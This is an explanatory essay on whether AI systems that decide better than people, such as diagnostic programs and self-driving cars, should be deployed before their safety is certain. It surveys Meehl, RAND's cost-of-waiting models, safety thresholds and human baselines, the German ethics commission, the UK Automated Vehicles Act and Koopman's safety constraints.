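# Should AI that decides better than people be used before its safety is certain, and how safe must it be?

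## What the question asks

Hospitals, carmakers, courts and armies now let software make some decisions that people used to make, such as when a car should brake, which patient gets a scan first and which prisoner gets parole. In some of these tasks the software makes fewer mistakes than people did. It can also make mistakes that nobody foresaw, and testing before use does not rule them all out. Engineers, regulators, doctors and philosophers disagree about whether to use such a system anyway and how safe it must be first.

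Suppose a group of hospitals must identify the few patients with bad headaches who are bleeding into the brain. In this invented example, doctors mistakenly send home 30 of every 1,000 patients with a bleed, while a program that learned from past cases sends home 20. Most of those 20 have faint, early bleeds that doctors also miss. A handful have large bleeds that any junior doctor would have seen, and nobody can explain why the program missed them. If the hospitals switch to the program, ten more of every 1,000 patients with a bleed will get treatment in time. But the program will also make a kind of error that the hospitals cannot describe in advance, and some patients whom a doctor would have saved will come to harm.

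*Decision quality* means how good the outcomes of a decision-maker's choices are, on average, by a stated measure. The program is better by the measure used above, missed bleeds per 1,000, but it might be worse by another. If it also sent 200 healthy people for unnecessary scans where the doctors sent 100, a hospital short of scanners could reasonably prefer the doctors. *Operational uncertainty* is what remains unknown, after testing, about how a system will behave in real use. For example, the hospitals know the program's error rate on past patients but not what it will be after the radiology department buys a new scanner.

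A *safety threshold* is the highest level of risk at which the system may be used. The *human baseline* is the human performance we compare the system with, which here is the average of the hospitals' own doctors. The *operating domain* is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which the makers designed the system and the authorities approved it. For example, it might include adults with headaches but not children or people with head injuries. *Delegation* means letting a system make and carry out decisions without a person approving each one. If the program only flags scans for a doctor to read, the hospitals have delegated nothing to it, however accurate it is.

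### Three questions that people run together

Disputes about such systems tend to mix up three things:

- whether the system is better than the people it would replace;
- how sure anyone can be of that;
- who may decide to use it.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two. Suppose the figures of 20 and 30 came from two separate groups of 1,000 patients. With counts that small, chance alone could produce a gap of ten (the standard error of the difference is about seven). A bigger trial would reduce that uncertainty, but it would provide little evidence about very rare failures and none about the new scanner.

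Even if everyone were certain that the program's miss rate would stay at 20 in 1,000, someone would still need the authority to put it in charge. The doctors answer for their patients, the hospital board pays for the program, a regulator licenses it, and a patient who arrives unconscious cannot agree to anything. One person can say that the program is more accurate and another that nobody asked the patients, and both can be right, which is one reason these arguments go on so long.

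### Where the comparison with people comes from

People were asking whether a formula could beat an expert long before machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. On the whole, this count predicted better than prison psychiatrists who used their own judgement on the same kind of cases.

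Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered the studies of this sort in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether, given a set of facts about a person, it is better to let an expert weigh them up informally (the clinical method) or to put them through a fixed formula or table (the statistical method). According to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant comparisons, depending on how strict the criteria were, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Nearly all the predictions concerned reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training, and Meehl declined to generalise much beyond them.

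Four decades later, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered a far larger body of evidence, 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two methods were about equal in 64, and the clinician was clearly more accurate in 8. A clear difference meant roughly 60% correct against 50%. Both methods had to judge the same people, and the clinician always had at least as much information as the formula and usually more, so the comparison favoured the clinicians if anything. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl also corrected the one exception from 1954, which Meehl should have scored as a tie because the study contained a statistical error.

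Nearly half of these results are ties, so the case for the formula rests partly on its being cheaper. Still, the results are strong evidence about decision quality, though they have much less to do with operational uncertainty. Burgess's count was often wrong, but anyone with a pencil could work out beforehand what it would predict for any prisoner. With a system that learns its own rules from millions of examples, people can have good evidence that it is more accurate without being able to work out what it will do.

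### Where "how safe is safe enough" comes from

Meehl's comparison leaves out how much harm people should tolerate. The usual starting point for that question is *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, a 1969 article by Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles. Starr reasoned that societies had already found acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and accidental deaths through trial, error and correction, so accident records should show where the balance lay. Economists call this method revealed preferences.

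Starr compared activities such as mining, driving, flying and electricity supply, and suggested three patterns. People accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. They judge other risks against the death rate from disease. The risk they accept grows with roughly the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make about eight times the risk acceptable.

Starr's numbers did not hold up well. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to his data. For voluntary activities they got an exponent of 1.8 instead of 3. For involuntary ones they got about 6, from only three points (Starr's fourth, natural hazards, had no benefit figure). The two lines crossed, so any fixed ratio between them, such as 1,000, looked speculative. Valuing electricity in a different but equally reasonable way cut its benefit from about $1,000 per person to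 at most about $100. They also pointed out that accident records show the risk people lived with, which may be far from the risk they thought they were taking.

So nobody should take a threshold directly from Starr's curves. But his distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk has more support. Otway and Cohen agreed that control over a risk, and the chance to avoid it, seem to affect whether people accept it. For example, a passenger chooses to get into a driverless taxi, but a cyclist in the next lane did not choose to ride beside it.

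### Relative and absolute thresholds

There are two basic kinds of safety threshold. An *absolute threshold* sets a maximum number of harms, such as 50 injury crashes per 100 million kilometres. A *relative threshold* compares the system with people. In driving, the common relative threshold is a *positive risk balance*, which requires that a system cause no more total harm than the people it replaces. Regulators have so far used relative thresholds. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that both the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping and the European Union's rules for automated vehicles take human driving as the baseline.

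A relative threshold and an absolute limit can lead to opposite decisions about the same car. Suppose a self-driving car causes 80 injury crashes per 100 million kilometres on streets where people cause 100. It passes the relative threshold but fails an absolute limit of 50, and a regulator who insists on 50 keeps people at the wheel who do worse than the car. But a relative threshold changes with how well people drive. If police cracked down on drunk driving and the human figure fell to 70, the same car would fail the threshold it used to pass.

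Blumenthal's *Approaches to Assessing+Communicating about AV Safety* rates comparison with human drivers as strong in concept but weak in practice, and absolute safety goals as the reverse. The comparison is weak in practice largely because there is too little data on how people drive in the conditions where a system will operate. The research organisation RAND supports a threshold relative to human drivers, but its *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concedes that manufacturers might then make cars only as safe as the rule requires, even when they could make them safer.

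Other industries have rules that fit neither description neatly. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists several, including "generally at least as good as", which compares a new system with what already exists, and "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires the operator to keep reducing a risk until going further would be unreasonable. This last rule sets no fixed number and makes no comparison with people, so its users have to argue about what is reasonable. The study treats "safe enough" as an argument as well as a number.

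Any threshold has to apply to a particular measure of harm, usually an average, and averages can hide rare disasters. Suppose the hospitals see 1,000 bleeds a year and can choose between two programs. One misses 20 every year. The other misses 10 in nineteen years out of twenty and 150 in the twentieth, when an update goes wrong. The second program misses fewer on average, 17 a year, but does far more harm in its worst year. Forty doctors rarely make the same mistake in the same week, but a program can have a *shared failure*, in which one defect makes every copy fail in the same way at the same time.

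An average can also improve while some people end up worse off. Koopman and Widen, who write on the safety of automated vehicles, therefore apply a separate test of whether a car shifts risk onto vulnerable people, which it could fail even with a positive risk balance. A fleet's total harm becomes known only after it has driven a very long way, and *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023) concludes that such totals are useful for judging a policy over the long run but give weak support to a decision to deploy now.

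### Which people?

A relative threshold also needs a choice of human baseline, and that choice alone can reverse the answer. In another invented example, a company wants to run driverless taxis in a city centre, where its cars cause 80 injury crashes per 100 million kilometres. People drive 100 million kilometres a year on the same streets and have 100 injury crashes. Drunk, exhausted or distracted drivers cover 10 million of those kilometres and cause 37 of the crashes. The other drivers cover 90 million and cause 63, or 70 per 100 million. The national average is 60 per 100 million, because motorways are safer than city streets, and the rate for professional drivers in the centre is 50.

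| Human baseline | Injury crashes per 100 million km | The taxis, at 80, are |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers, all roads in the country | 60 | worse |
| All drivers, city centre | 100 | better |
| Unimpaired drivers, city centre | 70 | worse |
| Professional drivers, city centre | 50 | worse |
| Impaired drivers, city centre | 370 | much better |

The national figure is the easiest to reject because it describes a different operating domain. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends using loss rates from the domain where the cars will operate instead of a generic national statistic. The European rules tie their criteria to the operating domain, but according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, the United Nations regulation does not.

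Choosing among the other rows is harder, and it depends on what the comparison is for. If the aim is to predict how many people will get hurt, the right baseline is whoever would otherwise have been driving. Taxis that mostly carry people home from bars replace some of the drivers in the last row and prevent many crashes. The same taxis would cause extra crashes if their passengers would otherwise have taken buses with professional drivers. If the aim is to decide what conduct to license, the careful driver seems the better baseline, since no authority licenses people to drive drunk. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) notes that the United Nations regulation includes a model of a careful human driver for this kind of comparison.

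In 1954 Meehl considered comparing formulas with the best person available, and thought this would change few of his results. In one of the studies he used, Melton had fourteen counsellors predict the college grades of 543 students. Eleven did worse than a formula with two variables, and the other three did better by margins that could have been chance. The best performer on one occasion may just have been lucky, so finding out whether any expert is reliably better would mean following the same experts over time. Even a reliably better expert could not see every patient.

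The comparison must also test the AI and people on the same cases. In Burgess's parole study, the two psychiatrists were right in 85% and 80% of the cases where they predicted success, against 76% for the count. But they had put an unknown number of men in a "doubtful" category, while the count produced a prediction for every man. (When they predicted failure, they were right in 30% and 51% of cases, against 69% for the count.) A driverless car that stops operating in heavy rain has the same advantage over a person who has to drive in it.

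The people exposed to the risk also judge the human baseline differently. Hulse and colleagues found in 2018 that pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) links this to pedestrians' and cyclists' greater exposure to human driving errors. The same paper cites experiments by Liu and colleagues in which respondents would accept automated cars only if they were far safer than human drivers.

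### Three positions

On one view, people should use a system as soon as it passes a safety threshold, even a modest one such as being safer than the average driver, because waiting until it is nearly perfect also leads to deaths. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* estimates how many road deaths such a wait would cause.

Another view is that a system must perform much better than people before it is used, because how it will behave is still partly unknown, one defect can affect every copy, and many of the people it could harm never agreed to the risk.

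Others argue that people should keep making certain decisions no matter how accurate machines become, because the person affected is owed a human who judges the case and is accountable for the result.

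## The case for using a system once it outperforms people

Suppose the hospitals with the headache program see 1,000 patients with a bleed each year. The program sends home ten fewer of them than the doctors do, so if the hospitals spend a year gathering more evidence before switching, ten more patients will go home untreated. These ten are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them afterwards.

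This argument against delay does not require the program to be free of hidden faults. Suppose a year's trial would reveal any such fault, which would otherwise cause 100 extra missed bleeds before anyone noticed. If the chance of a fault is 1 in 20, the trial prevents five missed bleeds on average and costs ten, so the hospitals should skip it. If the chance is 1 in 5, it prevents twenty and they should run it. On this view, uncertainty is a reason to wait only if waiting would reduce it, and only if the harm avoided is greater than the harm of the wait. (The sum is much harder to do when one fault could cause a catastrophe.)

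Human performance is also uncertain. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, point out that accuracy varies considerably between clinicians and can change over time for the same clinician. Hospitals do not test doctors on a large set of cases before each shift, so a patient who prefers the doctor because the program is unpredictable may be choosing an unmeasured risk over a measured one.

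This point is much weaker for large groups of people, though. American road crashes killed about 35,200 people in 2015 and more than 37,000 in 2016, so a regulator can roughly forecast next year's deaths from human driving, which nobody can do for a new kind of car.

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) discusses the claim that any work that slows automation, including work on ethics, indirectly harms the people who die in the meantime. It calls this perhaps the strongest argument against such research, but gives several replies. The philosopher Patrick Lin has argued that total deaths could fall while more cyclists die, which the public might reject. Cars that behave unacceptably would also lose public trust. The safety benefit was also still speculative when the paper appeared. This last reply matters most here because the case against delay requires good evidence that the system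 is better.

### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimated the effects of delaying the introduction of self-driving cars in the United States. It compared letting consumers use the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

The user of the underlying model has to supply nearly all the facts. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list the inputs:

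- how fast total driving grows, and how much safer ordinary cars become;
- when self-driving cars arrive, how widely they spread and how much they change the amount people travel;
- how safe the new cars are at first and later, and whether cars already sold can receive the improvements.

The model uses these inputs to estimate road deaths in each year, with and without self-driving cars. It does not predict the inputs, and the web page for the public version, RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), calls the forces behind them "deeply uncertain". Kalra and Groves therefore ran 500 scenarios. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reports that the 10% policy saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions over 15 years. Over 30 years, it saved more in all conditions, often by more than half a million lives. Waiting came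 close to saving as many lives only when the cars improved quickly without being widely used, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios for introducing self-driving cars. In the first, consumers can buy cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles driven after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which reach consumers in 2040. These cars take 30 years to account for 80% of miles and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

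The initial 10% safety advantage contributes very little to these totals. If cars with that advantage drove 5% of American miles, they would prevent about 185 of 37,000 deaths a year (37,000 × 0.05 × 0.10). Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles would prevent about 26,600. So nearly all the benefit of selling early comes from getting much safer cars into wide use sooner, either because the cars learn from experience on the road or because buyers, who replace their cars slowly, start switching earlier.

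A rough calculation can separate these two effects. It assumes that human drivers would otherwise cause 37,000 deaths every year, that adoption and safety both rise in straight lines, and that every self-driving car gets the latest software. The result is 780,000 lives saved in RAND's early scenario and 400,000 in the late one. Both totals are lower than RAND's because RAND assumed that travel would grow, but the ratio of early to late is almost the same. The other rows below vary the assumptions.

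| What happens | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Sales start in 2020, with cars 10% safer | 780,000 |
| Sales start in 2025, with cars 37% safer | 660,000 |
| Sales start in 2035, with cars 90% safer | 530,000 |
| Sales start in 2040, with cars 90% safer | 400,000 |
| Sales start in 2020, stop after a bad crash in 2025 and resume in 2045 with cars 90% safer | 280,000 |

The rows for 2025 and 2035 assume the cars improve just as fast before anyone can buy them. (Adoption takes 40 years if sales start by 2025 and 30 years if they start or resume later.) Even so, waiting until 2035 leads to about 250,000 more deaths, because buyers start replacing their cars 15 years later. So in this pair of scenarios, starting adoption earlier matters more than improving the cars through experience on the road.

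It is not very surprising that early sale did better in every long-run scenario. If the cars are safer than the people they replace from the first day, and early sale never slows later progress, then selling early can hardly increase deaths. The result could reverse only if one of those conditions failed.

Extra travel is one way this could happen. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, cite an estimate that driverless cars could increase the miles people travel by up to 14%, because they would carry people who cannot drive now. If all cars were 10% safer per mile and people travelled 14% further, deaths would rise by about 3% (0.90 × 1.14 = 1.026). This would be a problem only in the early years, before the cars became much safer.

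A public backlash could do more damage. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Groves warned that early deaths might put the whole technology "on ice for 20 years", as in the last row of the table. On these rough figures, selling in 2020 is better than waiting until 2040 unless the chance of a freeze is above about three in four. But if waiting only five years would remove the danger of a freeze, then waiting is better once the chance of a freeze from selling in 2020 is above about one in four.

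Kalra and Groves accepted that "just better than average" might be too permissive given what the public expects of machines, and suggested that a middle ground might save the most lives. They did not conclude that 10% was the right threshold. Kalra also acknowledged that no accepted method existed for telling whether a car had reached a given threshold. RAND paid for the work from gifts and its own income. It disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of the self-driving company Nuro, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

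In a 2016 commentary for RAND, Kalra had considered an even lower standard, under which regulators might allow cars that are not yet as safe as human drivers because experience on the road could improve them fast enough to save more lives overall. She added that other benefits, such as free time on the journey, might outweigh some extra crashes, since people already accept the risk of a crash whenever they get into a car. But this policy goes well beyond using a system once it outperforms people, since some people would die in the first years to save others who travel later.

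### When human driving becomes hard to justify

Sparrow and Howard think it is unethical to sell driverless cars until the cars are safer than human drivers. But they also think that once the cars pose less risk to other people than human drivers do, the law should eventually stop humans from driving.

Sparrow and Howard start from the idea that people arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to endanger others who have not consented. The public tolerates the danger of cars because it needs transport, and it resents any danger beyond that, as the strong support for drunk-driving laws shows. If a driverless car can make the same trip with less risk to others, a person who drives instead would be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", because they add a danger that the trip does not require.

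Sparrow and Howard consider the objection that devices that stop cars from speeding would also save many lives, yet the public has not demanded that they be compulsory. They reply that a speed limiter takes something away from drivers, while a driverless car frees them from a chore, so the public will have less sympathy for people who refuse driverless cars. This may predict public opinion well, but it does not fully answer the moral objection. If adding any avoidable risk were wrong, it would already be wrong to drive at 50 km/h where 40 would do. The argument also needs the premise that people lose little by giving up driving. That seems true for most commuters, but less true for someone who loves driving or lives where driverless cars do not operate.

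Sparrow and Howard note that a car can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers, because a small share of drivers, who are young or reckless, cause most road deaths. This was true of the taxis in the city-centre example, so a sober driver who switched to one would, on average, make the streets slightly more dangerous.

Sparrow and Howard think the level of safety required of driverless cars depends on one's ethical theory. Someone who judges policies by their total consequences will introduce the cars as soon as they are safer than the average driver. Someone who thinks more about what we owe each individual may wait until they are safer than most drivers, or even the best. Sparrow and Howard expect engineers to progress quickly from the first standard to the stricter ones. If that takes longer, they lean towards introducing the cars once they are safer than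 the average driver, because they think governments should be inclined to consider total consequences in public health, and that a delay would risk many lives to protect a few.

Being safer than the average driver seems a better threshold for allowing self-driving cars than for banning human drivers. If the cars are only allowed, a careful driver can keep driving. A ban would stop her too, and the comparison with drunk driving does not apply to her until the car is safer than she is. Until then, a government could defend the ban by the total number of lives saved, but not by claiming that her driving adds danger.

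Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, reach a similar conclusion if certain conditions hold. They compare ordinary driving with drunk driving, and argue that the usual reasons for compulsory vaccination also support requiring people to use autonomous vehicles. They would ban the production, sale and purchase of new standard vehicles. Sparrow and Howard likewise expect the law to begin with new cars, because owners keep a car for about ten years and many would resist an outright ban on driving.

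### When a less accurate system might still be better

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring argue that hospitals may sometimes use a system that is slightly *less* accurate than the clinicians it replaces. Their human baseline is the best clinician who is reasonably available. They deliberately take a hard case, in which the system diagnoses deadly diseases and makes the decision without a doctor. By accuracy they mean the share of all predictions that are correct:

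accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all predictions

Their first reason is cost. A hospital that saves money by using a cheaper system can treat other patients, and the overall gain may be greater than the harm from the system's extra errors. They cite a study of screening for diabetic eye disease in Singapore, which estimated savings of about $15 million a year by 2050. That study found no loss of accuracy, however, so it shows that savings are possible but doesn't test whether they can outweigh the harm from extra errors.

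Mainz and colleagues limit when a hospital may trade accuracy for savings. The saved money has to produce a net medical benefit, and patients may be owed some minimum level of accuracy however much a less accurate system saves. The kind of benefit matters too. Suppose a hospital adopts a cheap system that misses slightly more stomach cancers, and spends the savings on better care for broken ankles, which are far more common. A utilitarian would accept this if total welfare rose. Many other philosophers would reject it because they think no number of slightly better ankles can justify letting someone die of an undetected cancer. Mainz and colleagues do not settle this dispute, but they say their argument still applies when a hospital accepts lower accuracy for a less severe disease in order to detect or treat a more severe one.

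So to justify a cheaper, less accurate system, a hospital has to know where the savings will go, not just how large they are. If the savings from the cancer system simply go into the general budget, the cancer patients bear a risk and nobody can identify the patients who benefit.

Their second reason is that speed can matter more than accuracy when a slow decision does severe harm and unnecessary treatment does little by comparison. Their example is sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that kills about 30% of the people who get it. Each hour's delay in treatment raises the risk of death by about 8%. A program called Sepsis Watch can predict sepsis a median of five hours before its clinical signs appear.

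To show how speed could outweigh accuracy, they invent a group of 100 patients. The doctors judge 90 correctly, miss 5 cases of sepsis and raise 5 false alarms. The program judges only 80 correctly, with 10 missed cases and 10 false alarms. All the patients with missed sepsis die. But the doctors reach their diagnoses later, and 10 patients whom they diagnose correctly die because treatment comes too late. The total is 15 deaths with the doctors and 10 with the program. (The paper describes all 100 patients as having sepsis, but then there could be no false alarms, so the figures only work if some did not have it.)

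The example assumes that early treatment saves every patient the program correctly identifies, which is optimistic. It also assumes that false alarms are nearly harmless. Mainz and colleagues regard antibiotics and intravenous fluids as very safe for individual patients, but they acknowledge that overusing antibiotics can lead to resistance.

Even with more cautious numbers, the example shows that accuracy can be the wrong measure of decision quality. It gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed case and leaves out when the answer arrives. If we count deaths instead, the sepsis program makes better decisions than the doctors. The argument from speed is a reason to choose the measure carefully, and someone who insists that a system must outperform people could accept it. The argument from cost requires a larger concession, because some patients really would get worse decisions so that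 others could benefit.

### From "may use" to "must use"

Sparrow and Howard expect courts to move toward treating it as wrong not to use a system that is better than people. A pedestrian might sue a driver who took the wheel when the car could have driven itself more safely. Injured people might also sue a carmaker for offering manual control at all, arguing that the design's danger outweighs its usefulness.

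Amelie Sophie Berz, who teaches law at Oxford, is more sceptical about such a duty in English law. In *From Optional to Obligatory*, published on Oxford Law Blogs, she argues that statistical superiority alone does not oblige a professional to use an AI device or follow its advice. To win a negligence claim, a patient whose doctor missed an early cancer that a device might have found must prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care. The court would weigh the size of the risk, the gravity of the harm, the cost of precautions and the usefulness of what the doctor did.

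Berz thinks the doctor often cannot know enough about the risk. Even if the device performed well in tests, she may not know whether the test patients resembled her own. She would also have to compare the device with her own judgement, and an average for all doctors is weak evidence of her skill. English courts are already cautious about deciding individual cases from statistics. In a 2002 case about contraceptive pills and cardiovascular injuries, the court asked whether the pills had doubled the risk. Berz notes that this test needs complete and sound data, and that judges also consider whether a causal link is plausible.

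She separates a duty to use a device from a duty to follow it. To have a duty to use it, a doctor would usually need information about the data behind the device and its known limitations. To have a duty to follow it, the doctor would also need some way to check how it reached the particular result. TheAI headache program is an example of why the duty to follow is harder to defend. A junior doctor who can see a large bleed on the scan should not send the patient home just because the program found nothing, even though the program misses fewer bleeds overall.

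Much of this reply is about what an individual doctor can know, and that can change. Berz expects official guidance to supply some of the missing knowledge. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, for example, has the resources to compare a device with current practice and recommend it. If it did, a doctor who ignored the device would find it harder to defend herself. But the change could be slow, because under a rule from a 1957 case, *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. If enough respectable doctors go on working without the device, the law may protect them well after the evidence favors using it.

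Ignorance is also a weaker excuse for a hospital board than for a single doctor, because the board can count how many bleeds its doctors miss and run the program on the same scans. If the board found that the program reliably missed far fewer, it would need some other reason for leaving the program switched off.

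## The case for demanding a margin and limiting who bears the risk

The hospital board would have such a reason if the program made its mistakes on different patients than the doctors do. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients with a bleed are under 30. The doctors miss 2 of these young patients and 28 of the others, while the program misses 8 of the young patients and 12 of the others. Switching to the program still prevents ten missed bleeds overall, but the chance of missing a young patient's bleed rises from 2% to 8%.

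Many safety engineers, lawyers and victims' groups would object to a switch like this even though the program does better on average. They think a system should, at a minimum, do less harm than the people it replaces. They also want a margin, in case the estimates are too optimistic, and limits on who bears the risk. Most of the detailed proposals are about driving.

### A positive balance of risks

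In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, headed by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), introduced the idea of a positive risk balance. The report's second rule lets a government license automated systems only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". The third rule allows systems that meet this condition on the road despite risks that no technology can remove.

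The commission asked for an actual reduction in harm, whereas people now often use the term for cars that are merely no more dangerous than human drivers. Nor did it treat a positive balance as sufficient. Its fifth rule asks for cars that pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and its ninth forbids those who create the risks of traffic to sacrifice people who have no part in them. The ministry's summary, which iMOVE reproduces, was blunter and called automated driving an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. The commission itself wrote only that automated driving "may be" ethically required, and it denied that greater safety alone could justify forcing people to use it. (So it would probably have opposed the ban on human driving that Sparrow and Howard expect.)

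The commission's best argument for protecting individuals comes from its discussion of unavoidable crashes. It thought carmakers could program cars to minimise the number of victims, provided that this reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people who can't be identified beforehand. Everyone starts out with a lower risk, so the policy is in the interest even of the people it later harms.

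This argument fails for any group that knows in advance that its risk will rise. If driverless cars raise a cyclist's yearly chance of death from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 25,000, the comparison with a vaccine doesn't hold for her, however many motorists the cars save. The commission applied the argument to crash programming, but it seems to apply equally well to licensing. The commission also asked that everyone's risk fall by the same amount, which the argument doesn't require, because a policy can be in everyone's interest even if it reduces some people's risk more than others'.

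### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the Secretary of State for Transport to draw up principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the principles aim to ensure that the vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that Britain's roads are safer with the vehicles than without them.

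A car can meet one of these aims and miss the other. The taxis in the city-centre example would make the roads safer if they replaced a typical mix of drivers, but they crashed more often than unimpaired drivers, and so presumably more often than careful and competent ones. Taxis that drive as well as any careful person could still make the roads more dangerous by taking passengers from buses.

The transport writer Andrew Miller complains in *Ten Times Safer* (Changing Lanes, 2026) that this kind of standard sounds reasonable only until one remembers that human driving killed more than 40,000 Americans in 2023. This is a little unfair, because that figure includes the victims of drunk and reckless drivers, whom the British standard leaves out. A more serious problem is that accident records don't separate careful and competent drivers from the rest, so nobody can look up their crash rate.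 The Department for Transport has commissioned research on what the public takes "careful and competent" to mean, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

The government is still putting the Act into effect. In June 2026 it published ten draft principles for consultation until 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The principles will guide decisions on new vehicles and a yearly evaluation of fleets on the road, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), which says the full system is expected by late 2027. The draft principles do not cover the moment when a car hands control back to a person, which the government plans to address in other rules.

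Neither of the Act's two aims concerns how the risk is distributed, but when the bill was before Parliament, the government also promised a principle on equality and fairness. PACTS (2024), a road-safety group, says the principle is meant to ensure that automated vehicles do not leave vulnerable road users worse off.

### Koopman's school crossing

The engineer Philip Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that every car in the United States becomes autonomous tomorrow and that road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. All 10,000 of the dead are children on marked crossings in school zones, killed by speeding cars that had just run red lights. The cars easily have a positive risk balance, but Koopman guesses that the dead children would matter far more to the public than the 30,000 lives saved, and he thinks with good reason.

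People might react this way because the victims are children, because their risk has risen enormously, because the cars broke the law, or because one obvious repair would have prevented all the deaths. Other invented cases help to separate these explanations. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe one in which pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death involves a car that rolled through a stop sign. Pedestrians are much safer, so anyone who still objects must be objecting to the lawbreaking or to the company's failure to fix it.

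In another of Koopman's cases, affluent people ride in robotaxis at no risk of death, while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. The United States had 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, so about 22,600 pedestrians would die each year. If nobody else died on the roads, total deaths would fall by about 17,400 even though about 15,000 more pedestrians were dying. The objection is that pedestrians would face more danger so that passengers could be safer, and it applies even if nobody breaks the law.

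Much of Koopman's argument is a prediction about what the public will accept, and someone who cares only about total deaths could reply that the public should reconsider. That reply is weak in the robotaxi case, because pedestrians would be right to think the cars were more dangerous for them.

The school-crossing case is less decisive. In practice nobody would face a permanent choice between these cars and human drivers, because the company could make the cars stop at red lights. If it couldn't, returning to human driving would kill 30,000 more people a year, and that seems wrong. Koopman doesn't deny that saving lives overall is good, but he would start with cars that meet the other requirements, even if they save somewhat fewer lives, and reduce deaths further over time.

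### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman concludes that no single score can define acceptable safety. Suppose a regulator rated cars by a formula such as this, in which a lower score is better:

score = (w₁ × passenger deaths) + (w₂ × pedestrian deaths) + (w₃ × red lights run)

Somebody has to choose the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Whatever they are, a company can make up for extra pedestrian deaths by saving enough passengers. Koopman instead uses an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, *satisficing*, which means setting a threshold for each requirement and accepting any design that meets them all. A design that fails one is unacceptable however well it does on the rest. Once it meets them all, there is no reason to hold it back for further improvement. His list has eight constraints:

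- **Positive risk balance:** the cars do no more harm overall than comparable vehicles driven by people.
- **Defensive driving:** they avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, including crashes that would be someone else's fault.
- **No transfer of risk:** they do not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group of road users.
- **No unreasonable risk:** they have no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall.
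- **Traffic law:** they obey the rules of the road except where a reasonable driver would be justified in breaking them.
- **No negligence:** they do nothing that could cost a human driver their licence.
- **Industry standards:** they conform to the relevant safety and security standards.
- **Transport as a whole:** they do not increase harm per head of population, for example by adding traffic or drawing people away from safer public transport.

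Even the constraints that look redundant address separate problems. American regulators mostly look for particular defects, and a car can have a high crash rate without one. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Regulators might find nothing to recall, yet the streets could become much more dangerous, because most drivers today are older and safer. The constraint on defensive driving covers harm for which the company may never be legally at fault, such as injuries when other drivers keep running into the back of robotaxis that brake without warning.

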